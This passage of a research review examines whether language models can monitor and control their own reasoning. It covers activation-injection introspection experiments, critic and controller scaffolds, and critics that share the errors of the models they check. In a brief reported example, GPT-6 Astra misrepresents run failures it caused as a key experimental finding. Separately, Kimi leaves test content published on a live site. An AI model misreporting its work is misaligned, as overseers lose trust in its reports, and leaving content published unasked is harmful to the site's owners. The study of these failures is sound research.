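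Gemma can also have an internal detection signal that doesn't show up in its answer. Removing the direction associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent at a lower injection strength, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. Refusal training may have taught the model to deny having thoughts.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They injected a concept only while the model processed the first turn of a conversation and removed it before asking about it, so the model had to rely on stored activations. The average probability of "yes" was 0.3 percent with an injection and 0.2 percent without. But when they read the middle and later layers as if they were the output, the two conditions differed clearly, though the difference faded in the last few layers.

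Adding a document that explained how a model might detect injections raised the probability of "yes" to 39.9 percent, with false alarms at only 0.8 percent. Some of this increase may reflect uncertainty rather than detection, because in some conditions injections also shifted answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points.

A model can adjust its activations on request earlier in training than it can report a disturbance in them. Kowalski and colleagues found that two Olmo models had control scores of about .38 after their initial training on text and .40 to .42 after all later training. Macar and colleagues tested the larger of these, Olmo 3.1 32B, and found that it could tell whether an injection had occurred only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. The earlier version may have had a signal that it could not yet report,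 but even then control and reporting would not depend on the same training.

### Noticing without naming

Models often detect that a concept has been injected into their activations without being able to identify it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two very large open models. Among coherent replies at the most favourable layers, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9 percent of trials but named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 percent were "apple".

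When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the reply began, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often, at least for injections in the later layers. Correct concept names also appeared later in the reply than wrong ones. They conclude that the model first detects an anomaly and then guesses the concept, and that it is sometimes right because the continuing injection pushes it towards that concept, as ordinary steering would.

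The controls also show that a "yes" can be unreliable. In one of the settings where detection looked most genuine, Qwen answered "yes" in 29 percent of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. It reported injections more often, so a general tendency to agree explains some of the detections but not all.

The mechanism in Gemma fits this account. Resetting the gates removed most of the detection, but Gemma's rate of naming the concept fell only from 57.7 to 46.2 percent when the experimenters had already written "Yes" for it. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports an even wider gap between detecting and naming in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images as well as text. The model reported 61 percent of injections but named the concept in 3.3 percent, less often than when it was steered without being asked about its thoughts. Gemma 3 27B was an exception, naming the concept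 more often when asked about its thoughts than when only steered.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues provide the main evidence that the content of an injected concept can influence a model's answer. They gave their Qwen model a list of nine concepts and read its choice from a late layer. With the most favourable prompt, it identified "programming" 99.9 percent of the time and "death" 89 percent, but never "cats" or "bread". Prompts that improved detection also tended to improve identification, although two larger models showed no such relation. The result shows that information about the concept survives in the stored activations, but not that the model recognises the concept as injected, since a leftover trace of "death" could make the model more likely to choose that word from a list by ordinary association.

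## Critic models and multi-call scaffolds as a meta level

If a model does not supervise a reply while writing it, further calls to a model can supervise it. A scaffold is program code that makes these calls, passes text between them and determines what happens next. One call may act as a critic that evaluates another call's output, using either a second model or the same model with a different prompt. Such systems can include both monitoring and control, but often the language model only monitors, and a fixed rule in the code handles control.

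### Self-Refine and Reflexion

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) used one model with three separate prompts to write an answer, give feedback on it, and revise it. The model sees all the earlier drafts and feedback each time it revises. The loop ends after at most four rounds, or sooner if the feedback contains a signal to stop. The model therefore does the monitoring and can end the loop, while the code triggers a revision after any other feedback.

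Across seven tasks, scores for GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 rose by about 20 percentage points on average. GPT-4's preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4 to 74.6, but its accuracy on school mathematics rose only from 92.9 to 93.1 percent. On 94 percent of the mathematics problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good, which left no criticism to use in revising the answer. Accuracy rose by more than five points when an outside source indicated which answers were wrong. One of the larger gains is doubtful because it came from the writing task on which Huang and colleagues found the first prompt incomplete.

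*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among an actor, an evaluator and a third call that writes a short lesson after each failure. The actor then retries with up to three of these lessons in its prompt. In one simulated household task, the model had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It took the mug, looked for the lamp on the wrong desk and failed. Its lesson was to find the lamp first, and the next attempt succeeded.

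The evaluator was often ordinary software rather than a language model. For factual questions, software compared the answer with the answer key. In the simulated house, the system generated a lesson when the model repeated an action and got the same result more than three times, or took more than 30 actions. With this rule, the system completed 130 of 134 tasks. For programming, the model wrote tests and ordinary software ran them.

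Reflexion's results depended heavily on these tests. GPT-4's success rate rose from 80.1 to 91.0 percent on one set of Python problems but fell from 80.1 to 77.1 percent on another. Among programs that passed the model's own tests, 1.4 percent were wrong on the first set and 16.3 percent on the second, so the loop often stopped too early on the second set. Shinn and colleagues also tested versions of the system with parts removed on 50 hard Rust problems. The full system solved 68 percent, and the model alone solved 60 percent. Without tests, the system solved only 52 percent, because it could not detect when a program was already correct and made harmful edits. It solved 60 percent when it had tests but no lessons. Each of these gaps is only four problems, but they suggest that the system needed both the error signal from the tests and the diagnosis in the lessons.

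### A small model that interrupts a larger one

Dong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-R1*, intervene while a reasoning model is still working. The reasoning model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 or 32 billion parameters, is the object level. A Qwen model with only 1.5 or 3 billion parameters supervises it in three stages:

1. **Planning.** The small model lists the problem's givens, goal and constraints without solving it, and rates it as easy, medium or difficult. This rating determines the style of reasoning and the limit on its length.
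2. **Regulation.** Software counts certain words in each chunk of five paragraphs. "Factual" words include "let", "therefore" and the equals sign, and "thinking" words include "wait" and "maybe". If either kind is too frequent, the small model checks the chunk for errors such as a miscalculation or circular reasoning. It also makes a check if too many chunks have gone by without one. If it finds an error, the software inserts its advice into the reasoning as though the larger model had written it.
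3. **Stopping.** At the length limit (30 chunks for a medium problem, 40 for a difficult one), the software inserts a sentence saying that the thinking is finished, and the larger model has to answer.

Fixed code determines when to check and when to stop. The small model judges whether there is an error, and the larger model may follow or ignore the advice.

Word counts are a poor error signal. The threshold for factual words is 0.6 percent of the tokens, so seven equals signs in a chunk of 1,000 tokens trigger a check. Correct algebra can easily contain that many. The trigger probably works more like a timer, with the small model doing the real monitoring.

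The 3-billion-parameter supervisor raised the 14-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems from 84.0 to 87.0 percent and cut its token use by 31 percent. In tests with the smaller supervisor, removing the checks lowered accuracy from 95.9 to 94.5 percent on school mathematics and from 94.5 to 93.8 percent on 500 harder problems, a difference of only three or four problems. The token savings came from planning and forced stopping, since removing either made the reasoning longer. Supervisors with 7 or 14 billion parameters were hardly any better, which suggests that most of the gain did not come from catching subtle errors.

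### Monitoring before the first attempt

Oh and Gobet proposed Monitor-Generate-Verify because models seldom recover from a bad initial line of reasoning, and they cite a resulting performance loss of nearly 20 percent. Oh then built a version based on the psychologist John Flavell's 1979 account of metacognition in *Before you ‹think›, monitor* (2025).

Llama 3.1 8B does every step that requires a language model. It first rates the problem's difficulty, d, from 0 to 1 and picks one of 20 strategies from a list. The code then allows it 400 + 400d tokens for a solution, so a problem rated .5 gets 600. The model scores its solution from 0 to 1 on coherence, plausibility, consistency and whether it answers the question. If the average is at least .85, the code stops. Otherwise it starts another round, up to a maximum of three, with the scores feeding into a new difficulty rating. The prompt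 for the next attempt also includes the previous strategy, reasoning and diagnosis. At the end, the code returns the attempt with the highest average score.

On 659 school mathematics problems, this system scored 75.4 percent, compared with 68.4 percent for Self-Refine. It needed fewer attempts (1.3 against 2.0) but more time (9.6 seconds against 7.0). It solved about 70 percent of the problems in the first round, so later rounds can have added only about five points.

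It is less clear whether the difficulty rating helped, because Oh did not test a version without it. GPT-4 had also produced the list of strategies from problems in the same collection, so a stronger model's advice about such problems could explain much of the gain.

### A harness built on two ratings

Cao and colleagues built a harness, another word for a scaffold, around the self-ratings described earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 does all the reasoning, and its weights don't change. Each question goes through up to five steps:

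1. **Rating before solving.** The model gives a score from 0 to 1 for its feeling that it knows the answer, with a short reason. The prompt forbids any calculation.
2. **Solving and rating.** The model sees this first score and reason, and writes its reasoning and an answer. In the same call, it scores its confidence in the answer and gives a reason.
3. **Deciding.** A classifier takes the two scores and decides whether to accept the answer or try again.
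4. **Retrying.** The next attempt sees the earlier answers, their confidence scores and the reasons for those scores. The prompt asks for a different method that addresses the stated doubts. The harness allows four attempts in all.
5. **Selecting.** If there are several attempts, a separate call reads them in random order and chooses one by number. The code then copies that answer word for word.

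The classifier is a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between right and wrong answers on a graph of the two scores. Cao and colleagues fitted it to Sonnet's scores on 100 marked problems from outside the benchmarks and converted its output into a probability that the answer is right. In the version they describe in detail, the harness stops when this probability reaches 0.7.

For Sonnet, the classifier separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than the rating after solving did (AUROC .757 against .745). The classifiers helped more with calibration. For example, the open model GPT-OSS gave ratings with an AUROC of .87 but a calibration error of .41, which its classifier reduced to .06.

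The harness's restrictions on each call are as important as the information it passes on. It omits the earlier reasoning from a retry, because a model that reads its failed derivation may repeat the same mistake. It also prevents the selecting call from writing its own answer, because models asked to select often produced an answer that appeared in none of the attempts.

The selecting call also doesn't see any confidence scores. Sonnet's scores vary much more between problems (standard deviation .270) than between attempts at the same problem (median standard deviation .048). A score can therefore help identify a doubtful question without showing which of several answers to it is best.

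### One question through the loop

Cao and colleagues trace how Sonnet handled a question asking in which Vietnamese province the Ming general Mu Sheng suffered his first major defeat. The correct answer is Nam Dinh. Before attempting the question, Sonnet gave itself a score of .30. It then answered Nghe An, placing the defeat in a later uprising, and rated its confidence at .18. The harness called for another attempt.

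The prompt for the second attempt included the answer Nghe An, its score of .18 and the reason for that score. This time, Sonnet identified the defeat as the Battle of Bo Co in 1408 and answered Nam Dinh. The harness rejected this answer and again prompted Sonnet to try a different approach. On the third attempt, Sonnet kept the battle but placed it in Ninh Binh, and on the fourth it answered Thai Binh. The selecting call then received all four attempts and chose Nam Dinh.

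The low scores correctly triggered a retry, but they did not stop the harness at the correct answer, and the instruction to try something different led Sonnet away from it. Selection then recovered the correct answer, although one success with four candidates is weak evidence of skill. The retry values reported for this example are also above 1, which is impossible for a product of two scores between 0 and 1, so the trace is more reliable for the order of events than for the classifier's exact decisions.

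In another example, the first rating was again .30, but Sonnet rated its finished program at .99 and the harness stopped after one correct attempt. If the harness had used only the first rating, it might have kept retrying a problem the model had already solved.

### Gains and costs

The main test used 1,859 questions from three benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 48.0 to 60.0 percent on expert-level science questions, from 74.3 to 84.3 percent on programming, and from 36.1 to 41.1 percent on problems with images. Cao and colleagues compared the harness with four other ways of using extra computation:

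| Method | Accuracy | Attempts | Cost per question | Extra cost per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 | – |
| Self-Refine | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 | 4 cents |
| Budget forcing: add "Wait" when the model stops early | 51.5% | 1.0 | $0.67 | 12 cents |
| Reranking: a reward model picks from four answers | 49.8% | 4.0 | $1.32 | 69 cents |
| Aggregator: a language model reads four attempts and answers | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 | 21 cents |
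| Metacognitive harness | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 | 6 cents |

The harness is the most accurate method, at 2.7 times the cost of a single answer. Self-Refine improves accuracy less but costs slightly less per point gained. The costs are only approximate. On the science questions, Self-Refine appears cheaper than a single answer, even though it starts by producing one.

At least one of the harness's attempts was right on 62.2 percent of the questions, compared with 60.5 percent for the aggregator's four independent attempts. About half of the harness's lead over the aggregator therefore came from finding a right answer on more questions, and the rest came from choosing better among its attempts. On 5.3 percent of all questions, the harness produced a right answer but ended with a wrong one.

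Cao and colleagues chose Sonnet because it gave the best ratings of the nine models they examined. It was the only one to pass all their checks for discrimination and calibration, so other models may gain less.

### Whether the ratings produced the gain

Cao and colleagues attribute the improvement to well-directed retries, but their test is too small to show this. On 100 benchmark questions, Sonnet alone scored 44.0 percent and the harness scored 47.0 percent. A version that retried at random, with the same average number of attempts, scored 45.7 percent. The 95 percent interval for the harness runs from 37 to 57 percent, so its advantage over random retries could easily be due to chance. Even a perfect selector could have reached only 53 percent with four attempts.

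The evidence is stronger that the ratings help decide when to stop. When the harness stopped after one attempt, the answer was right 76.7 percent of the time, compared with 42.6 percent when the stopping was random. The gains were also concentrated on questions with a low first confidence score, where accuracy rose from 16 to 42 percent. On questions with a high first score, it fell from 67 to 64 percent.

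These results show that a control rule can use the information in Sonnet's ratings. They don't show whether Sonnet can control its own work, because researchers supplied the rule, marked the problems used to fit it and wrote the code that carries it out. Sonnet's reasoning length did not consistently follow its confidence, but that doesn't establish a lack of control, because the experiment never let Sonnet choose between stopping and trying again.

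### Controllers that are language models

A language model can also make the control decisions. In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter controller to supervise a separate reasoning model whose weights stay fixed. At the ends of paragraphs, the controller reads the reasoning so far and chooses one of four actions: continue, think more concisely, skip unnecessary steps, or conclude. Every action except "continue" adds a short instruction to the reasoning.

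The controller learned by reinforcement learning, from results alone. Wrong solutions earned −1, and right ones earned

1 + .5 · (L<sub>max</sub> − L) / (L<sub>max</sub> − L<sub>min</sub>)

where L is the number of tokens the reasoning model wrote, and L<sub>max</sub> and L<sub>min</sub> are the longest and shortest right solutions to the same problem. Three right solutions of 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens would earn 1.5, 1.25 and 1. A short solution therefore earns a bonus only if it is right.

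On four benchmarks, the controller raised the average accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model it had trained with from 53.3 to 59.0 percent, and the model wrote 47 percent fewer tokens. Without further training, the controller also raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 71.0 to 74.1 percent. Much larger models without such training did worse as controllers. When GPT-5.6-Luna was the controller, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one set of mathematics problems fell from 85.2 to 76.4 percent, because GPT-5.6-Luna often cut reasoning short on difficult problems. Controlling another model's reasoning seems to require more than general ability, and training seems to improve it. But the controller sees only the written reasoning, so its success is not evidence that the reasoning model has private knowledge of its own state.

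Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, used the same model for both levels. Workers attempted a task, and a controller assessed their output, proposed next steps, judged which was worth the resources it would use, and sent out new work. The controller kept a short written summary and could search a store of the full outputs. In the comparison system, "direct control", the model chose each action in a single call after reading the whole history. Both systems used the same workers and the same limit on model calls.

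The staged controller scored higher than direct control in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On a test of rebuilding computer programs, GPT-5.5 scored 71.5 percent with the staged controller and 63.7 percent with direct control, which stopped after using about 18 percent of the 1,200 calls allowed. But with a limit of 400 calls, Claude Opus 4.8 did worse with the staged controller (56.6 against 62.7 percent), because deliberation also uses calls. The experiment can't show which feature helped, since the systems differed in their stages, summaries and use of stored work.

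The controller's assessments were sometimes much better than the workers' own. On olympiad proofs, the confidence ratings that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave as a worker had an AUROC of .55, close to chance, while its verdicts as a controller reached .88. The difference was smaller for the other models. Better verdicts didn't always lead to better final choices, and on one benchmark Gemini chose slightly better under direct control.

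### Whether a scaffold is part of the system's mind

The designs differ most in where the decisions are made:

| Design | What it monitors | What the next call receives | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | The draft | All drafts and feedback | The model, within a fixed limit |
| Reflexion | Success or failure | Written lessons | A test, a rule or a model |
| Meta-R1 | Word counts, then the reasoning | Advice inside the reasoning | Code and a small model |
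| Monitor-Generate-Verify | Difficulty and four quality scores | Strategy, reasoning and diagnosis | The model picks a strategy; code stops |
| The harness of Cao and colleagues | Two self-ratings | Answers, ratings and reasons | A fitted classifier |
| MetaCtrl | The written reasoning | A short instruction | A second, trained model |
| The controller of Dahal and colleagues | All the work so far | Selected work and instructions | The same model in another role |

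Nelson and Narens's framework supports calling such a system as a whole metacognitive, because the framework's levels are roles that separate programs can fill. In Cao and colleagues' harness, the classifier receives information about the solver and changes what the solver does next. The classifier also contains a very simple model of the solver, fitted to how often Sonnet is right at each pair of ratings. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) likewise places metacognition in a level above an agent's working loop.

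The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, whom Dahal and colleagues cite, argued more broadly that tools outside the head can be part of a person's mind. On this view, a man with memory loss who always carries a notebook, and trusts it as others trust their memory, stores some of his beliefs in it. By the same reasoning, software might be part of a system that supervises itself.

The main objection is that the supervision comes from outside the agent. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (2025) distinguishes intrinsic metacognition, which an agent carries out itself, from extrinsic metacognition, which human designers impose on it. Extrinsic mechanisms adapt poorly when tasks change or the agent improves. Cao and colleagues' classifier has this weakness, since it would need new marked problems if the meaning of Sonnet's ratings changed.

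The notebook comparison also doesn't fit this harness, because the man consults his notebook but Sonnet doesn't consult the classifier. Instead, the classifier acts on Sonnet, much as a teacher might ask how sure a student is and then decide whether the student should redo the problem. The teacher and student together have monitoring and control, but this doesn't show that the student can decide when to check an answer.

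We can reasonably call the harness as a whole metacognitive in Nelson and Narens's sense, as long as we don't credit Sonnet with the control. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests asking of each result what the system monitors, how we know, and whether the outcome changes later steps. To test Sonnet's own control, researchers could show it the same ratings and let it choose whether to stop or retry, with the same limit on attempts. Dahal and colleagues' direct-control system comes close to this test, because the model makes every such choice itself. But they could not measure its judgments of the candidate answers as they did for the staged controller, so we don't know how closely its choices followed its confidence.

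## Whether a critic judges independently of the model it checks

A scaffold can use a separate call, the critic, to check a model's output, but the critic may make the same mistakes as the model. The system then gains little, even if the critic is fairly accurate on its own.

### Two critics with the same miss rate

Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers. It is unsure about 70 and would flag these itself, but it is confident in the other 30. Two critics each miss 30 percent of the errors, and for simplicity neither flags a correct answer. The independent critic misses errors at random, while the overlapping critic misses exactly the 30 in which the model is confident.

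| | Independent critic | Overlapping critic |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful errors caught | 49 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
| Confident errors caught | 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| All errors caught by the critic | 70 | 70 |
| Errors caught by the model or the critic | 91 | 70 |

The model and the independent critic together miss 9 of the 30 errors, while the model and the overlapping critic miss all 30, even though the two critics would score equally if tested without the model. Adding a second independent critic would reduce the 9 to about 3, but adding copies of the overlapping critic would not catch any more errors.

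The share of errors that nobody catches is

P(both miss) = P(model misses) × P(critic misses | model misses)

The last factor is .30 for the independent critic and 1 for the overlapping one, and it can't be worked out from the critic's overall detection rate. Likewise, in Fleming and Daw's second-order model, the evaluator can't detect errors when its evidence is a copy of the evidence behind the choice.

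### Four kinds of independence

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, separates four conditions that people tend to run together when they call a review independent:

| Independence | Condition | Influence it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The critic has not seen the conversation that produced the work | The reasoning that led to the error |
| Temporal | The critic has no memory of earlier reviews | Its own previous verdicts |
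| Structural | The critic is not subordinate to the author | Deference |
| Model | The critic is a different model | The author's particular weights |

A critic that is the same model in a fresh session has the same weights, so if the model firmly "believes" Sydney is the capital of Australia, the critic will too. A different model has different weights, but it may have learned the same false belief, because developers train on similar text. Song cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

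### A new session and a second look

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested context independence with Claude Opus 4.6. The model wrote 30 pieces in Korean (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), and five errors were planted in each in separate sessions. Claude then reviewed the pieces under four conditions. One of these, a second review in the same session, controlled for the effect of reviewing twice.

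Precision (P) is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, and recall (R) is the share of planted errors that the review found. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R). Here, F1 is calculated for each review and then averaged.

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session, once | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Same session, second time | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| New session, with the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
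| New session, with the work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

The review in a new session was better than the second review in the old session (p = .004 after correction for multiple tests), but not significantly better than a single review in the old session (p = .26). So if a developer wants a second review, a new session is the better place for it.

Song's original version of the paper made that broader claim based on the first of three runs. The revised version averages the runs and excludes one same-session run, because 92 percent of that run's findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. If Song had kept this run, the difference would have been significant.

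Language confounds even the narrower result, because Claude reviewed in Korean in the old session and in English in the new one. English may help the model reason, but it may also have lowered the new session's scores, because the scoring program compared the findings with Korean descriptions.

Song suggests that the second look added noise, though the number of reported problems hardly changed (5.6 per piece on the first look and 5.5 on the second). Fewer of the problems reported on the second look were correct. The planted errors were not mistakes Claude had made through its own reasoning during the conversation, so the experiment may understate how much a misleading history can affect a reviewer.

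### Memory and deference

There is less evidence on how a critic's memory affects its judgment. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system of language models that writes and checks proofs for open mathematical problems. On one problem, a critic with access to the history accepted intermediate versions of a proof seven times, while a fresh critic rejected all of them. Human referees later judged the proof incomplete, so the fresh critic was right.

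This result comes from a single problem, and a critic that rejects nearly everything will also reject wrong solutions. On another problem, the system's critic rejected every version of a solution that the referees considered correct apart from minor revisions. On a third, a critic accepted a solution that relied on a technical claim its references didn't prove. GPT-5.5-Pro, given only that solution, partly identified the weak point but asked for just minor revisions. A fresh critic can evidently still fail to recognise how serious a gap is.

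Song describes a pilot that bears on deference, in which a worker, a verifier and a director handled a task in turn. The verifier and director could see the earlier conclusions and confirmed them. Song doesn't rely on this result, and the pilot can't show whether the later models deferred to the worker because of its position or found its conclusions convincing. A critic can also agree too readily when it doesn't know whose work it is checking.

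### Accepting one's own errors

The clearest evidence that models tend to agree with their own wrong answers comes from medical images. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models that take both images and text. Each model answered questions from five datasets, on topics such as which side of the body a finding is on, and then judged its own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0 percent of their wrong answers.

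A lenient verifier would accept many wrong answers from anyone. Jin and colleagues therefore had all six models judge wrong answers from all six, with the same prompt and without naming the author. In simplified form, their statistical model is

log-odds of acceptance = leniency of the verifier + plausibility of the author's errors + s

where s applies only if the verifier and the author are the same model. The odds ratio e<sup>s</sup> is 1 if authorship makes no difference. It was above 1 for all six models, ranging from 2.32 to 8.53. A verifier that accepts half of comparable errors by other models would thus accept about 70 percent of its own at the lower ratio and 90 percent at the higher.

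The prompt hid the author, so the models can't have been deferring to a name. They may have made the same mistake twice, which is a simpler explanation than that they recognised their own phrasing. When Jin and colleagues had a model solve a question again without seeing its wrong answer, the new answer repeated or agreed with the old error 79.0 percent of the time. This is close to the overlapping critic in the invented example, and neither a fresh context nor hiding the answer removes the problem.

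The effect can persist when a system feeds the verdict back to the model. In a five-round loop, 66.9 to 96.0 percent of initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, ended up wrong and accepted. The loop corrected only 1.5 to 5.9 percent.

More capable models can also misjudge their own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests of leading models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI regularly do. In one test, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit for an experiment so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

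A model may judge its work by the same standards it used to produce it. In the same tests, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart where Epoch's designer made a simple one. If the model treats more information as better design, it would probably approve the cluttered chart when reviewing it.

### A different model as critic

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared models checking their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of other families. They measured what a verifier would add if a system kept sampling answers until the verifier accepted one:

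verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose 60 percent of a model's answers are right, and a verifier accepts 90 percent of the right ones. If it also accepts 30 percent of the wrong ones, then 82 percent of the accepted answers are right (.54/(.54 + .12)), a gain of 22 points over the original 60 percent. If it accepts 80 percent of the wrong ones, as a model might when checking its own errors, the gain is only 3 points.

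Checking answers from other model families gave the largest gains, and self-checking gave the smallest. The gains also shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. Part of this pattern may arise because a strong model checking itself starts from a high score and has little room to improve, while the same model checking other families also sees answers from weaker models. The rate of accepting wrong answers is better evidence because it isn't limited in this way. Verifiers that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

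Song tested other models as critics of longer work by having GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models review the same 30 pieces. GPT-5.4's F1 was 32.3 percent and Claude's in a new session was 28.6 percent, but the difference was not significant. The small Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0 percent, so a different model isn't automatically a better critic.

The two stronger reviewers found partly different errors. In the first run, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85, or 56.7 percent. Two reviews by Claude in new sessions together found 42.7 percent. Other pairings of runs gave lower totals, but even the worst mixed pair (44.7 percent) found more than the best pair of Claude reviews.

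These reviewers were still far from independent, presumably because some errors are easier for any reviewer to find. If they had been independent, they would have had about 24 errors in common (56 × 64/150) and found 96 different errors in total.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from using a different model and how much from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. On the 29 pieces with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The best choice may also depend on the material, since Claude scored higher than GPT-5.4 on code (40.7 against 37.2 percent) but much lower on tutorials (24.5 against 42.1 percent).

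A different model has its own gaps in knowledge. Song attributed 187 of the other models' 1,995 false alarms to such gaps. In most of these, the reviewer reported that a tool or feature didn't exist, apparently because the model hadn't learned about it.

### Critics for agents

When an agent edits files and runs commands, a critic can check those actions as well as the final answer. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 ways of organising such checks, using seven coding models and about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench (work done by typing commands) and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). Without added checks, only 6 to 14 percent of the turns in which agents edited something were followed by a recognised check before the next edit or the end of the run.

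In the self-checking designs, when the agent tried to finish, the scaffold either prompted it to check its work or rejected the work with an instruction to continue. In the critic designs, a separate model, Qwen3.7-Plus, started in a fresh context, ran its own tests and returned its findings, but couldn't edit the work.

| Design | Terminal-Bench: gain in points | Cost relative to no added checks | SWE-bench: gain in points | Cost relative to no added checks |
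|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early request to recheck | +4.8 | 1.13 | +4.1 | 1.20 |
| Early rejection | +6.0 | 1.60–1.76* | +6.2 | 1.48–1.56* |
| Separate critic, four designs | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04 |

*Range for all the designs that reject the work.

The critic improved results on SWE-bench only slightly more than the best self-check did, so its main advantage was lower cost. Some of the saving came from token prices, since a million output tokens cost $1.19 from the critic and $5.37 from the most expensive coding models. In a third test, human raters compared games, interactive pages and similar products. They preferred products made with the critic designs to those made with no added checks by a net 13.2 to 23.8 points, compared with only 2.7 points for early self-checking.

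Self-checking can also cause failures. In one task, Kimi-K2.7-Code had to set up a site, and it passed when it wasn't asked to recheck its work. When asked to recheck, it published test content to the site, left it there, and failed.

The evidence is mixed on whether a critic should judge without seeing the agent's context. On Terminal-Bench, showing it the agent's full history as well as the changes raised the gain by about 2.5 points. On SWE-bench, the history helped one design and hurt the other, and on the visual tasks it made the results worse. Including the history also raised the critic's own cost by 29 to 43 percent on the two coding benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing the critic only the requirements and the changes by default, which is sensible on cost grounds.

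They also varied whether the critic worked from the requirements alone or took the agent's claims into account. Ignoring the claims was better by 1.0 to 1.5 points in three comparisons and worse by 2.2 in the fourth. With so few tasks, this is weak evidence that the agent's claims mislead a critic.

The critic was a different model, but it also came with a fresh context and new test results, so the experiment doesn't show that using a different model is what helped. On Terminal-Bench, the two coding models from the critic's own Qwen family gained the most, averaging 14.9 and 10.4 points over the four designs. But on SWE-bench they gained only 1.2 and 4.0 points, while Kimi gained 17.

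A critic can help by providing new evidence. In one case, Qwen3.7-Max had rewritten an old COBOL program in Python, and the new version passed the agent's own checks. The critic tried a subtraction with a negative result and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign where the original did not. The agent could reproduce and repair this failure without trusting the critic's opinion.

Adding critics raised accuracy on Terminal-Bench with diminishing returns, from 62.7 percent with one critic to 64.4 with two and 65.8 with four. Four successive rounds by one critic reached 66.1 percent at a higher cost. The gains from adding critics could shrink because the critics miss the same faults, or because the agent can't fix some of the faults they find.

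### Where self-review helps

A model can usefully check itself when the check draws on information that the first answer didn't use. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) had small open models choose the answer option with the highest average log-probability and then judge whether that option was true. On school science questions, the judgment raised Qwen-7B's AUROC from .555 to .886. The average log-probability largely measures how natural the wording is, so asking directly about truth added a lot of information.

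On questions about common misconceptions, the same check raised Qwen-7B's AUROC only from .593 to .667 and lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B's from .614 to .494. If a model has learned a misconception, both the answer and the check are likely to reflect it. Phalod cautions that the two sets of questions differ in other ways. The DeepSeek model did worse with self-checking on the science questions too.

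Self-review works better where checking is easier than solving, as with Stav and colleagues' satisfiability problems. Lu and colleagues likewise found that verifiers helped most on mathematical and logical tasks, but self-checking added little on any of their tasks. They suggest this is because reasoning models already do much of the checking while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 percent of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Such phrases are weak evidence of real checking, but the explanation is plausible.

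Jin and colleagues tried to make the check easier than the original question. Suppose a model says that a scan shows fluid around the left lung and then accepts this answer. Their method, MirageCheck, takes three steps, all with the same model:

1. **Contrast.** The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer. If it now says the right lung, it writes a neutral question that would decide between the two, such as which side shows fluid.
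2. **Measure.** A fresh call sees only the scan and this question, and records what is visible.
3. **Bind.** Another call receives the recorded observation and both answers in random order, and decides which one the observation supports. The system keeps its acceptance only if this is the original answer.

MirageCheck uses the second answer to determine what to look for but doesn't count it as a vote. It lowered the acceptance rate for wrong answers by an average of 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that hid the original answer, and it improved accuracy when right and wrong answers counted equally. Every step still uses the same weights, so the method works only if the model can make the smaller observation correctly.
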